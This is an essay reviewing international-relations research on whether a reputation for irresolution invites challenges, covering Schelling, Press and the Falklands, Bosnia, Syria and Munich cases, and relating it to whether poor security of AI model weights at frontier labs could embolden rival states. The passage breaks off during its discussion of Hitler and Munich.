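# Does Looking Irresolute Invite Challenges? The Evidence from International Relations and Its Bearing on AI Lab Security

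## What irresolution means, and why AI lab security raises the question

In international relations, a state is irresolute when others think it unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to get or keep what it wants. Governments have long considered this impression dangerous, arguing that a state that backs down will face new challenges, possibly far from where it gave ground. Scholars have disputed this for decades. Some find that past retreats raise the risk of new challenges, as the economist Thomas Schelling's account of deterrence predicts. Others, including the political scientist Daryl Press, find that rivals focus on a state's current power and interests and give little weight to its record.

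President Harry Truman made the claim to the American public in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, two months after North Korea invaded South Korea (Truman Library, 1950). He said the free nations could have stopped at diplomatic protests, but that would have been appeasement, and the 1930s had shown where appeasement led. If aggression succeeded in Korea, it would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". He was arguing that what the United States did in Korea would change what its enemies tried in other countries. Truman also said that the Koreans had a right to be free, but this argument did not depend on that right.

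His sentence combines several ideas. A successful conquest may encourage further conquest because it makes the conqueror stronger, because it proves that conquest pays, or because the defenders have shown that they lack the will to fight. Irresolution refers only to that lack of will.

Governments have accepted heavy losses to avoid looking irresolute. According to Robert Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988), the United States said it fought in Vietnam less to save the country than to prevent what defeat might set off, including a belief abroad that it lacked resolve. Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misread one another, thought the feared consequences never came, and he was struck by how little either superpower had suffered from its major retreats during the Cold War. He was interpreting a handful of cases, and other scholars have since examined many more.

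### Resolve, reputation and deterrence

Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses, and even risk war, to get or keep what it wants. The United States showed resolve in Korea by moving five divisions into combat in less than eight weeks. Resolve differs from strength. Jervis points out that a government might knowingly fight a losing war to impress third countries, because fighting from a weak position shows that it is willing to fight. Irresolution is low resolve as others perceive it, and they can misjudge it, as Hitler did in the summer of 1939 when he doubted that Britain would fight.

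A reputation for resolve is what others believe about a state's resolve because of how it acted in the past. A government is relying on reputation if it expects its neighbour to give up a disputed island because the neighbour gave up another one five years ago. If it expects this because the neighbour's navy is in dock for repairs, it is judging current military strength instead, though the government's behaviour may look the same from outside in both cases.

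Credibility is how likely others think a state is to carry out a particular threat or promise. An American threat to fight for Hawaii is more credible than an American threat to fight for an uninhabited reef, even though the same government, with the same record, would be making both.

A challenge is a hostile move against a state's interests, such as a threat, a seizure or an attack. North Korea's invasion was plainly one. Theft and spying are harder to classify, because states spy on friends as well as enemies and the victim may find out late or never. "Intrusion" is a more neutral word for them, and part of the dispute about AI labs is whether an intrusion is also a challenge.

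Deterrence means discouraging an act by shaping what the other side expects to follow from it. General deterrence discourages a rival from starting a dispute at all. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 was an attempt at this. In Truman's words, it "served notice" that its members would stand together. Immediate deterrence discourages a rival from attacking once a crisis has begun. For example, when an army has massed on a country's border, that country's ally might warn that it will fight.

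Either kind can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a government mines its harbour so that an invading fleet cannot land. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, as when the government leaves the harbour open but says it will bomb the invader's own ports. The threat works only if the invader believes it, while the mines work whatever the invader thinks of the defender's courage. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argues that a threat's force depends on how much harm its target thinks the other side can inflict and how likely the target thinks that harm is. Deterrence can fail if the two sides hold different beliefs about either.

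### Jervis's two models

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposite accounts of how wars begin. Scholars now call them the deterrence model and the spiral model, though Jervis called the first "deterrence theory".

In the deterrence model, conflict arises when aggressors meet too little firmness. A state that wants only to keep what it has makes a concession, hoping for better behaviour in return. The aggressor concludes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes new demands, backed by new threats. When the conceding state finally warns that it will fight, the aggressor does not believe the warning, goes too far and brings on a war. A 2017 teaching memo, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, identifies the conceding state's false hope and the aggressor's false confidence as the errors in this sequence.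 The model's remedy is to refuse concessions and threaten punishment. Truman's broadcast follows this reasoning almost exactly.

The model asks for a good deal more than the bare idea that threats can deter. Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists five assumptions behind it:

- the adversary is bent on expansion;
- the two sides have few interests in common;
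- the adversary knows that the defender wants only to keep what it has;
- the adversary reads concessions as weakness;
- the defender's credibility on one issue is tightly connected to its credibility on others.

Truman's "elsewhere" depends on the last assumption. Without that assumption, a retreat in Korea might still invite a second attack on Korea, but an aggressor would learn nothing about Berlin from it.

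The spiral model starts with two states whose differences are small enough to settle. One threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour to follow. The other, frightened or angry, arms itself and hardens its demands. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and he notes that some spirals begin when a state merely takes measures for its own safety. The model's remedy is conciliation. Glaser observes that its proponents see little connection between credibility on one issue and credibility on another, so they expect a state that gives way on a small matter to lose little beyond the matter itself.

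The Korean War provided another example of this within months of Truman's broadcast. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, Jervis writes, American leaders could see no reason why it should have felt alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

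Jervis thought that each model fits some adversaries, and that their supporters mostly disagree about what a particular adversary wants. Concessions embolden a state that is out for conquest, while threats provoke a state that is afraid. According to the MIT memo, firmness is safest when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, since such a state will take any concession as a sign of weakness. An aggressor that sincerely thinks itself the injured party may respond better to appeasement. Conceding to a strong state is also riskier than conceding to a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to believe that its threats produced the concession. Glaser's main objection is that neither model accounts for states that are both greedy and insecure.

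Jervis calls the two models the World War II model and the World War I model, but concedes that the wars fit them only roughly. He thinks war with Hitler would have come even if both sides had understood each other's intentions correctly, because each preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. He judges that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. That is hard to check, since by his own account a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all its records open.

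### From retreats to AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights its developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A competitor with stolen weights avoids nearly all of that cost and can run or adapt the model at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights. A state could gain more than the money saved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and remove the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* reports no confirmed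 public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers, according to security reviews that Hamza Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, describes from a *Financial Times* report.

Companies can copy a model without stealing its weights by using distillation, which means collecting the model's outputs and training a different model on them. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that China-based companies were doing this to American models (Kevin Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation needs no access to the weights, so securing them better would not stop it.

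The fear about irresolution goes beyond the loss of any one model. It is that a rival who sees weak security at a lab will conclude that the country will not defend what it values. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A rival state learns that an AI lab guards its weights badly.
2. It holds the lab's country responsible, and not only the company.
3. It concludes that the country will not bear costs to protect what it values.
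4. It therefore challenges the country more often, over AI or over something else.

Step 4 is Truman's claim in a new setting. Scholars have long studied the question it raises, which is whether observed retreats cause later challenges. If retreats do not, a reputation for irresolution would do a country little harm, however the country acquired it.

Steps 2 and 3 raise the separate question of whether rivals infer resolve from poor security at a private firm, on which there is far less direct evidence. A government that retreats does so by choice, under pressure and usually with the rival watching. A lab's security is largely a company's decision about money and convenience, and the government may not know how bad it is. A rival could conclude that the country is careless, or that it hasn't grasped what the technology is worth, without concluding that it is afraid to fight. Existing research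 has gaps on this question. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler (2020) reviewed a wave of new books and saw progress towards agreement that reputation matters, but they criticised the field for fixing on reputation for resolve and neglecting other kinds. They also found little work on the psychology of the observer, in this case the rival judging the lab.

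A rival may also simply notice an opening, without drawing any conclusion about character. An opening exists when theft is easy, while irresolution, as it bears on theft, is the belief that theft will go unpunished. Either can exist without the other. A warehouse with a broken fence offers an opening even in a town where the police pursue every thief, and a bank whose owners never report a robbery shows irresolution even if its vault is excellent.

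A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Suppose that a rival values a model's weights at V and thinks that an attempt to steal them will succeed with probability p. It expects punishment with probability q, at a cost of C, and the attempt itself costs k. Theft is then worth trying when

pV − qC − k > 0.

Better security lowers p and may raise k, which is deterrence by denial. A firmer government raises q or C, which is deterrence by punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 100, C is 60, k is 5, and both probabilities are one half. The expected gain is 50 − 30 − 5 = 15, so the rival goes ahead. If the lab improves its security until p is 0.2, the gain falls to −15, even though the rival's opinion of the country's resolve has not changed. If security stays the same but the rival comes to think punishment 90 per cent likely, the gain falls to −9, which also deters the theft.

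So a theft alone is poor evidence of what the rival believed. The two explanations predict different behavior beyond the theft itself. If the rival was only exploiting weak security, its intrusions should decline as security improves, and its conduct over a disputed island, for example, should stay the same. If it took the weak security as a sign of irresolution, it should also become bolder about the island.

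A point about concessions in the MIT memo complicates even that test. If a concession adds to the other side's power, that side may widen its aims because it can now take what it could not take before. Stolen weights might add to a rival's power in the same way. A rival that stole a leading model and then pressed harder elsewhere might be acting on its new strength, without having changed its opinion of the victim's resolve.

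The remedies differ as well. Threats of punishment divide the deterrence model from the spiral model because they may restrain an aggressor but may equally alarm a frightened state. Better security is less contentious. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative one, even when a state adopts it alone. Guarding a server better threatens nobody's territory, though a rival might still resent the technological lead that the server protects.

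## The view that backing down invites challenges

### Schelling's argument

The classic statement of the view is *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling first distinguished threats that everyone believes from threats that a country must work to make believable. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. In a crisis, the United States might well decide that a distant territory was not worth a war, and its enemies knew this.

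A government could answer such doubts by making its own retreat impossible, or at least very damaging. The American garrison in West Berlin, about 7,000 troops, had no hope of stopping the Soviet army. Schelling wrote bluntly that the soldiers could die, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end with them. Elsewhere the United States pledged its reputation. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling thought its main purpose was to convince China and the Soviet Union that America could no longer abandon the island without an intolerable loss of prestige.

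A pledge like that works only if breaking it would really damage the country's prestige. Schelling argued that commitments are interdependent, so the United States had to react in one place for the Soviets to believe that it would react in another. He imagined the United States letting the Soviets have California and then attacking them in full force when they reached for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise," he wrote, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas.

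The Soviets in this story might have learned that American leaders are timid, or they might have learned that the rules now left American soil open to seizure, without forming any opinion of American courage. Either lesson would lead them to seize Texas next, but only the first would give America a reputation for irresolution. Schelling did not separate the two sharply.

Schelling used Korea as an example twice. He thought that in May 1950 nobody could have predicted with confidence what the United States would do if North Korea attacked the South. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, although Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the attackers. Whoever ordered the invasion guessed wrong about the American response and got an expensive and risky war.

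In a well-known passage of *Arms and Influence*, he also wrote that the United States lost thirty thousand dead in Korea "to save face", and that it was "undoubtedly worth it". *Selling Schelling Short*, a later article in his defence, reprints the passage. By face he meant Soviet expectations about American behaviour, which he called "one of the most valuable assets we possess in world affairs". Part of the reason is that in May 1950 it was uncertain whether the Americans would fight for Korea, so the Soviets learned something new from the decision to fight. They would have learned nothing from an American defence of California, because they already expected it.

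Schelling put limits on this argument. He warned that a government would "cheapen the currency" if it made solemn pledges about every small piece of the world. He thought America's reputation with Soviet and Chinese leaders mattered far more than its reputation with anyone else. He also believed that the damage from a retreat depends on what others had expected. The Berlin Wall embarrassed the United States in 1961 because some people thought the country was obliged to stop it going up. The embarrassment would have been smaller if the United States had never seemed to claim rights in East Berlin. The Soviet government seems to have understood this during the Cuban missile crisis. It had promised weeks earlier that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of war, but it described the American blockade as piracy against Cuba so that it would not have to respond to it as an affront to the Soviet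 Union.

Scholars dispute how broadly Schelling meant his argument to apply. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, his critics mistook claims about the Soviet-American contest for general laws. On this reading, reputation matters most when the same two states expect to keep confronting each other, or when a third state faces a crisis much like an earlier one. The political scientist Paul Huth, whose 1997 survey the article quotes, read Schelling as making a stronger claim, that a reputation earned in one region matters a great deal everywhere. Huth thought the weakest part of that position was the claim that reputation is powerful compared with the forces and interests in the case at hand.

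### A two-round model

Game theorists have since worked out when an observer should draw a lesson from a retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, summarise the usual model. The defender knows how much a war would hurt it, but its challengers do not. A challenger that demands more will gain more if the defender gives way, but runs a greater risk that the defender will fight, so it has good reason to study how the defender answered earlier demands. A defender that gave way has shown that it preferred conceding to fighting, at least on that issue. Some states that would have left it alone now make a demand, and states that would have made one anyway ask for more.

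A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a defender is either firm or soft, and challengers think the two equally likely. In round one, a challenger makes a demand. Firm defenders stand their ground 90 per cent of the time and back down otherwise, perhaps because the issue is trivial. Soft defenders stand their ground 40 per cent of the time, either because they are bluffing or because the issue matters to them.

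Suppose there are 100 such defenders, 50 firm and 50 soft. In the first round, 45 firm and 20 soft defenders stand, while 5 firm and 30 soft ones retreat. Firm defenders therefore make up about 14 per cent of the 35 that retreat and about 69 per cent of the 65 that stand.

In round two a new demand arrives, and this time firm defenders always stand and soft ones always yield. The challenger gains 1 if the defender yields and loses 1.5 if it stands. Writing f for the chance that the defender is firm, a challenge is worth making when

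(1 − f) − 1.5f > 0,

that is, when f is below 0.4.

| What the challenger saw in round one | Chance that the defender is firm | Expected gain from a challenge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −0.25 | Leave it alone |
| A retreat | 14% | +0.64 | Challenge |
| A stand | 69% | −0.73 | Leave it alone |

One retreat leads challengers to target a defender they would otherwise have left alone. A stand has no observable effect, because they were already going to stay away. If challengers had started out thinking the defender only 30 per cent likely to be firm, they would have challenged it with or without a retreat, but a stand would have raised their estimate to 49 per cent and deterred them.

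So far the second dispute has been a simple repetition of the first. Schelling's claim was about disputes in different places, so the model needs some way for a lesson to get lost in transit. Let s be the probability that whatever made the defender firm or soft the first time also governs the second dispute. Otherwise the first dispute is irrelevant and the odds go back to even. After a retreat, the challenger's estimate becomes

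f = (s × 0.14) + ((1 − s) × 0.5),

and this falls below 0.4 only if s exceeds 0.28. In other words, the challenger does not have to be at all sure that the retreat is relevant. A little better than a one-in-four chance is enough.

That favours Schelling's side, but the figure depends on how close the challenger already was to acting. In the example, it had to lower its estimate only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the new dispute were over something the defender would fight for with everything it has, the challenger might lose 9 if the defender stood. It would then challenge only if f were below 10 per cent. Even a retreat that carried over completely would leave f at 14 per cent, so it would not challenge. A state can therefore abandon an uninhabited reef without endangering its capital.

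The lesson also depends on whether anyone expected a firm state to fight. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, give the example of the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which Japan and China both claim. America would lose little reputation by staying out of a conflict over the islands if nobody thinks its promise to defend Japan covers them, but staying out would be damaging if China, Japan or even governments in Latin America think it does. In the model, a case where nobody expects a fight is one where firm and soft defenders behave more alike. If firm defenders stood only 45 per cent of the time in round one and soft ones 40 per cent, a retreat would lower the chance that the defender is firm from 50 to about 48 per cent, and the challenger would not mount a challenge.

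### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands fits this reasoning closely. Argentina regarded the islands as an illegitimate British colony and had been trying to recover them for decades, but Britain was unwilling to force the islanders to accept a transfer. When Argentina's military government decided to invade, it was confident that Britain would not respond with force.

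The confidence came from Britain's record. According to the political scientist David Welch, whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote, the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had always been ready to deal since the Suez crisis of 1956 and had not relied on force. His most recent example was Rhodesia, where he thought Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its own subjects. He reasoned that if Britain would not fight for them, it was unlikely to fight for a few islands in the South Atlantic.

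These were all colonial retreats, and the junta did not need to believe that Britain would give up anything else. In the model, s was high for another colony, whatever it may have been for West Germany or the Isle of Wight. The junta was also wrong, since Britain sent a task force and retook the islands, but a challenger facing a 14 per cent chance of a firm defender will sometimes meet one. The mistake is consistent with the view that retreats invite challenges, which concerns what a rival will try and not whether the rival will succeed.

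The case has weaknesses as evidence. Most scholars of the war agree that the junta also wanted to divert attention from its troubles at home. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this, but think the invasion would probably not have happened if the junta had judged British resolve correctly. The accounts of Costa Méndez's reasoning were also written after the defeat, when he had an obvious motive to say that Britain's past conduct had misled him.

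The discussion of Suez and Rhodesia took place before the invasion. In the weeks between the landing and the arrival of the task force, Argentine representatives kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but no longer explained why they thought so. Anyone who studied only those weeks would conclude that the Argentines were judging Britain's interests and ignoring its reputation.

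### Disputes from 1816 to 2001

To find out whether such cases are typical, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a catalogue of 2,332 militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, which includes threats of force, shows of force and border violations as well as fighting. For each year, they counted every pair of states twice, once with each state as the possible challenger, so Britain and France in 1900 make two observations. They recorded a challenge only if the possible challenger started a dispute with the other state. This matters because a state that has just backed down may start a dispute to repair its image. If they had ignored who started it, that dispute would have looked like a challenge invited by the retreat.

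In their data, a state acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it fought and got everything it wanted. They left other outcomes out of the main measure because an observer could read them either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 militarily but showed great resolve by fighting a stronger enemy at all. Each reputation began at full strength in the year after the dispute and lost a tenth of that strength every year, so it was gone after ten years.

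Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the usual explanations for conflict: the relative and combined power of the two states, how democratic they were, whether they were neighbours or allies, whether either was a major power, and how disputes between a pair depend on its recent history. They also controlled for the number of disputes the potential target had been in over the previous ten years. This control matters most, because a state that is constantly in disputes has more chances to yield and is also more likely to be in another dispute.

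Without that count, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. With it, the state was more than twice as likely. So some of the raw association arose because some states were busier than others, but most of it remained. The association also held when they took retreats from a separate catalogue of international crises, and when they compared each pair of states only with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the pair, such as an old hatred.

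A doubling in likelihood is a large relative effect, but the absolute risk is still low. The 2,332 disputes over 186 years come to 12 or 13 a year worldwide, so any one state is very unlikely to start a dispute with any other in a given year. The increase would matter most to a state with many potential challengers. Many traditional measures of power had bigger effects than reputation. The effect of a recent retreat was slightly bigger than the difference between a pair of states containing one full autocracy and a pair of full democracies, a difference political scientists have written about extensively.

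Victories had the opposite effect. A state that had not fought and won in the previous ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. This result is less robust than the one for retreats, because it disappears if the analysis leaves out the number of past disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that this number should be included, since states that win wars tend to be in many disputes, which hides the benefit of winning. They also acknowledge that a victory may show a state's strength as much as its will, so the finding is weaker evidence about resolve than it first appears.

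The rest of their tests bear on how far a reputation spreads, which is roughly what s stands for in the model. They first excluded the state to which the target had yielded, leaving only bystanders. A retreat then raised the chance of a challenge by about 60 per cent, compared with over 100 per cent before. If reputation is the right explanation, governments that watched a retreat learned from it, but less than the government to which the target had yielded.

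Next they separated disputes over territory from all others. A state that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Backing down over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.067). They found much the same pattern for disputes about a country's form of government, but not for disputes about policy, a category that may include too many different kinds of dispute. Part of the fifteenfold difference could arise because some states have territory that other states want. But the difference between backing down over territory and backing down over other issues is what the model would predict if observers consider how similar the next dispute is to the last.

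The contrast matters for AI labs because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found the weakest effect across different kinds of issues, and a lesson drawn from poorly guarded software would have to carry over from one kind to another to affect a territorial dispute.

Finally, they asked whether a reputation belongs to a leader or to a country. They compared retreats by leaders still in office with retreats by leaders who had since left, and could not distinguish the effects. A new leader apparently inherits the predecessor's record.

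Sceptics such as Press predict that a retreat will make no difference to later challenges, so these results count against them, even though whatever made a state yield may also have made it a tempting target. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say, the results give less support to the strong version of Schelling's view, in which a retreat in any one place is dangerous everywhere.

### Rivals who meet again

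Earlier statistical work focused on states that faced the same opponent more than once. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) examined 58 cases of immediate deterrence in which a state tried to protect another country from attack. The attempt was more likely to fail if the defender had previously backed down under pressure from the same potential attacker.

Deterrence was also more likely to fail if the defender had been intransigent in the past. A simple theory of resolve cannot explain this, since a state that refused to bend last time should look firm this time. A rival that came away humiliated may have learned that the defender is firm but also gained a reason to resist it, as the spiral model would predict. Reciprocity, in which the defender answered firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions, was the policy that worked best in Huth's cases.

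In later studies, Huth and various co-authors also found that a conciliatory state fared worse when it next dealt with the same opponent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo consider these relatively easy cases for a theory of reputation, because the same two states are often disputing the same issue, so the lesson doesn't have to carry over to a different opponent or issue. But Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, argued from a re-analysis of Huth's cases that any earlier crisis between two states makes a later warning less likely to work, whichever state backed down. Many of Signorino and Tarar's (2006) results also contradict Huth's.

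Joseph Grieco's 2001 study of repeated challenges, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also discuss, found mixed evidence. States that had not used force in past crises were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, as Schelling would expect. But states that had suffered a defeat were less likely to face one, perhaps because some victors already had what they wanted.

Governments act as though a reputation for resolve is worth having. Dafoe and colleagues describe research by Todd Sechser, who reasoned that a state should care most about looking firm when its challenger is likely to threaten it again. He found that states resisted threats more often when the challenger was nearby, militarily powerful or had a history of aggression. Leaders also sometimes try to restore a damaged reputation. When Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, soon after the defeat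 in Vietnam, President Gerald Ford's administration responded aggressively to show that the United States still had the will to act.

This is evidence about what leaders believe, and they could all be mistaken. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* acknowledges that talk of reputation is sometimes only rhetoric, but says the concern was clearly sincere in cases like the American commitment to Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. It argues that sceptics must explain why governments would sacrifice so much to protect reputations for resolve if such reputations do not exist. One possible answer is that a government can observe its own anxieties far more easily than its rivals' thinking.

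### American threats against weaker states

Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, argue for this view using more recent cases, the American threats against the Bosnian Serbs, Serbia, Iraq and Syria between 1991 and 2013. The United States was much stronger than its opponent in every case, so an opponent who doubted its threats was more likely to doubt its willingness to carry them out than its ability to do so.

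They think reputation is only part of what makes a threat succeed. On their account, a threat succeeds when a government makes clear what it forbids, shows that it cares about the matter, has the forces to act and has shown that it is willing to use them. Opponents judge that willingness partly by how the government behaved in cases that resemble their own.

Harvey and Mitton's most detailed example is Bosnia. After a mortar attack killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo in August 1995, NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb forces. It paused on 1 September to allow talks. The Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, agreed to stop shelling the United Nations' safe areas and to open the roads into Sarajevo, but refused to pull back his heavy weapons. Harvey and Mitton think he had good reason to hold out, because NATO and the UN had repeatedly backed down or stopped bombing early over the preceding years.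 NATO resumed its attacks on 5 September, with artillery and cruise missiles in support, and by 14 September Mladić had given in. They think the second round of strikes convinced him that this campaign would be different. But the strikes also did a good deal of physical damage, and it is hard to tell how much he was swayed by a new view of NATO's resolve and how much by the destruction.

Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, seems to have applied the lesson of Bosnia to Kosovo. When the American envoy Richard Holbrooke reminded him late in 1998 that he faced massive bombing if he rejected the American terms, Milošević replied that he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". In March 1999 he told the German foreign minister that he could stand a lot of death and that the Western allies could not. NATO then bombed for 78 days, until he gave way. Remarks like these are the best evidence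 Harvey and Mitton have, since they come from Milošević himself, but a leader under threat has every reason to sound unimpressed in front of the people threatening him.

As in the Falklands case, Iraq's Saddam Hussein wrongly assumed that an opponent who had shown restraint before would do so again. American forces had not marched on Baghdad in 1991, and in 1998 the United States had punished him for defying UN disarmament resolutions with air strikes alone. According to Harvey and Mitton, he therefore expected air strikes again in 2003, or at worst an invasion that stopped short of the capital.

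Harvey and Mitton most wanted to explain the Syrian case, because commentators had used the work of Press, Jonathan Mercer and Ted Hopf to argue that President Barack Obama could safely drop his threat there. In August 2012 Obama called the use of chemical weapons a red line. The Syrian military then used them, and Harvey and Mitton count 11 attacks that brought no American response before the sarin attack of August 2013, which killed about 1,400 people. They think the lack of a response invited the larger attack. Obama then prepared air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. The United States had few interests of its own in Syria, so they attribute the threat's success partly to earlier American actions in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya. They count the outcome as a success despite later evidence that someone, probably the government, was using chlorine gas as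 a weapon.

Harvey and Mitton's explanation of Syria is less secure than their explanation of Kosovo. They quote nothing from President Bashar al-Assad about American resolve, and they infer what Russian officials must have told him. They also use America's record to explain both why Milošević and Saddam doubted its threats and why Assad believed one. By 2013 that record had come to include a long bombing campaign and the occupation of Iraq, so both explanations can be true. But a theory with several factors is hard to refute when each can be given any weight. Harvey and Mitton admit that, unless scholars fix the weights in advance, "it would be possible to explain any case after the fact".

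## The view that challengers judge present power and interests

The scholars whom commentators cited over Syria agree that a government loses little credibility by backing down, but for different reasons. Press argues that leaders have better evidence to judge by than an opponent's record. Mercer makes the psychological argument that people seldom attribute a rival's retreat to the rival's character. Hopf studied what Soviet leaders learned from American defeats and found that they mostly drew lessons other than that the United States lacked resolve. Refuting one of these arguments would not refute the others.

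### Power and interests in place of the record

Press stated the view most fully in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). Under his current calculus theory, a government finds a threat credible if it believes the other side has the power to carry it out and would serve its own interests by doing so. The opposing theory, which Press calls past actions theory, holds that credibility depends on a state's record of keeping or breaking its commitments. In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press concluded that threats are credible "if and only if" they promote substantial interests and have enough power behind them.

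To judge whether the United States would defend Japan, a Chinese planner would, on this theory, count the American ships in the western Pacific and consider how much the United States needs Japan, rather than look at what Obama did about Syria.

The theory can hold even if leaders remember past retreats. In the two-round model of the previous section, a retreat left the odds that the defender was firm at 1 to 6, or 14 per cent, and the challenger stayed away only if it put the chance of resistance at 40 per cent or more. Suppose the challenger then sees the defender's army arrive on the border, and judges that a defender that will fight is 20 times as likely to send it as one that will yield. The odds become 20 to 6, or 77 per cent. Without the retreat they would have been 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, so the challenger stays away in either case. Even a ratio of four to one would be enough to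 keep it away, since that would raise the estimate to 40 per cent.

In that example the record still matters a little, but present evidence outweighs it. Press goes further and claims that leaders in a crisis ignore an adversary's record when judging its threats. Because a strong state with a lot at stake often has a good record too, he needed to test this on crises where the two theories predict different things.

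### Khrushchev's deadlines, 1958 to 1962

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's threats over Berlin are a good test of this view. Between 1958 and 1961 he repeatedly threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin, and each time he let the deadline pass without doing so. The Americans and the British should have believed him less each time if they judged threats by his record, but more if they judged by power and interests, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing and Berlin mattered to Moscow as much as ever.

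Press searched American and British archives. According to a HuffPost article, he relied on official transcripts and declassified memos instead of public statements, which politicians make to persuade. He looked at whether officials predicted Soviet behavior from past Soviet actions or from the current balance of power and interests. He found a great deal of the second kind of reasoning, and Soviet credibility rose over the four years.

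Many of the same Americans then handled the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They had watched Khrushchev let his deadlines lapse, yet senior officials were convinced that he would answer any forceful American move against Cuba by immediately attacking Berlin.

Both cases call for some caution. Letting a deadline lapse is a mild retreat. Khrushchev gave up the date each time but kept the demand, and in August 1961 the East Germans built the Berlin Wall with his approval, so he did not simply back down. And when nuclear war is possible, a government has to plan even for threats it thinks unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of losing Berlin would have dominated any meeting in Washington, so alarm in the transcripts does not necessarily mean that officials believed the threats. But neither point explains why Soviet credibility rose. Even a series of mild retreats should have lowered it somewhat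 if anyone was judging the Soviets by their record.

The same officials worried about their own record. A Pentagon memo from March 1965, which The New Republic reproduces, weighted America's aims in Vietnam as 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat and the damage to "our reputation as a guarantor", 20 per cent to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to give the South Vietnamese a better life. Press noticed that leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions still assume that the enemy is studying theirs. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* offers one explanation, that leaders think the other government is more aggressive and less rational than their own. Press thought the lives and money "spent to maintain a country's record for keeping commitments are wasted".

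That conclusion goes beyond his Cold War evidence. The archives show how Americans and Britons judged the Soviets. To conclude that the United States can safely neglect its own record, one has to assume that Moscow judged Washington the same way.

### Hitler and the men he saw at Munich

The German crises of the 1930s are closer to the case people usually fear, in which a dictator judges democracies that have backed down. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) argued that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, whether or not the Allies had kept their earlier promises.

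The theory has to refer to the military balance as each person saw it, because Germans disagreed about the balance in 1938. During the crises over Austria and the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, many senior Germans thought it lay heavily against them. Hitler was more optimistic and thought that Britain and France were unprepared for war. He may have doubted Allied threats because he thought the Allies weak, or he may have found it easy to think them weak because they had never yet stopped him. A historian can tell these explanations apart only by finding out what he thought about Allied arms for reasons unrelated to Allied conduct.

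The best-known evidence against Press is a remark that Hitler made to his senior commanders ten days before he invaded Poland. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France had let him take the Sudetenland. In Hitler's speech to the commanders in chief (August 22, 1939), he told them, "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich." The Nuremberg translation, *Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland*, has "little worms" instead. This looks like the sequence Schelling's side would predict, in which the Allies backed down, Hitler concluded that they were weak, and he attacked.

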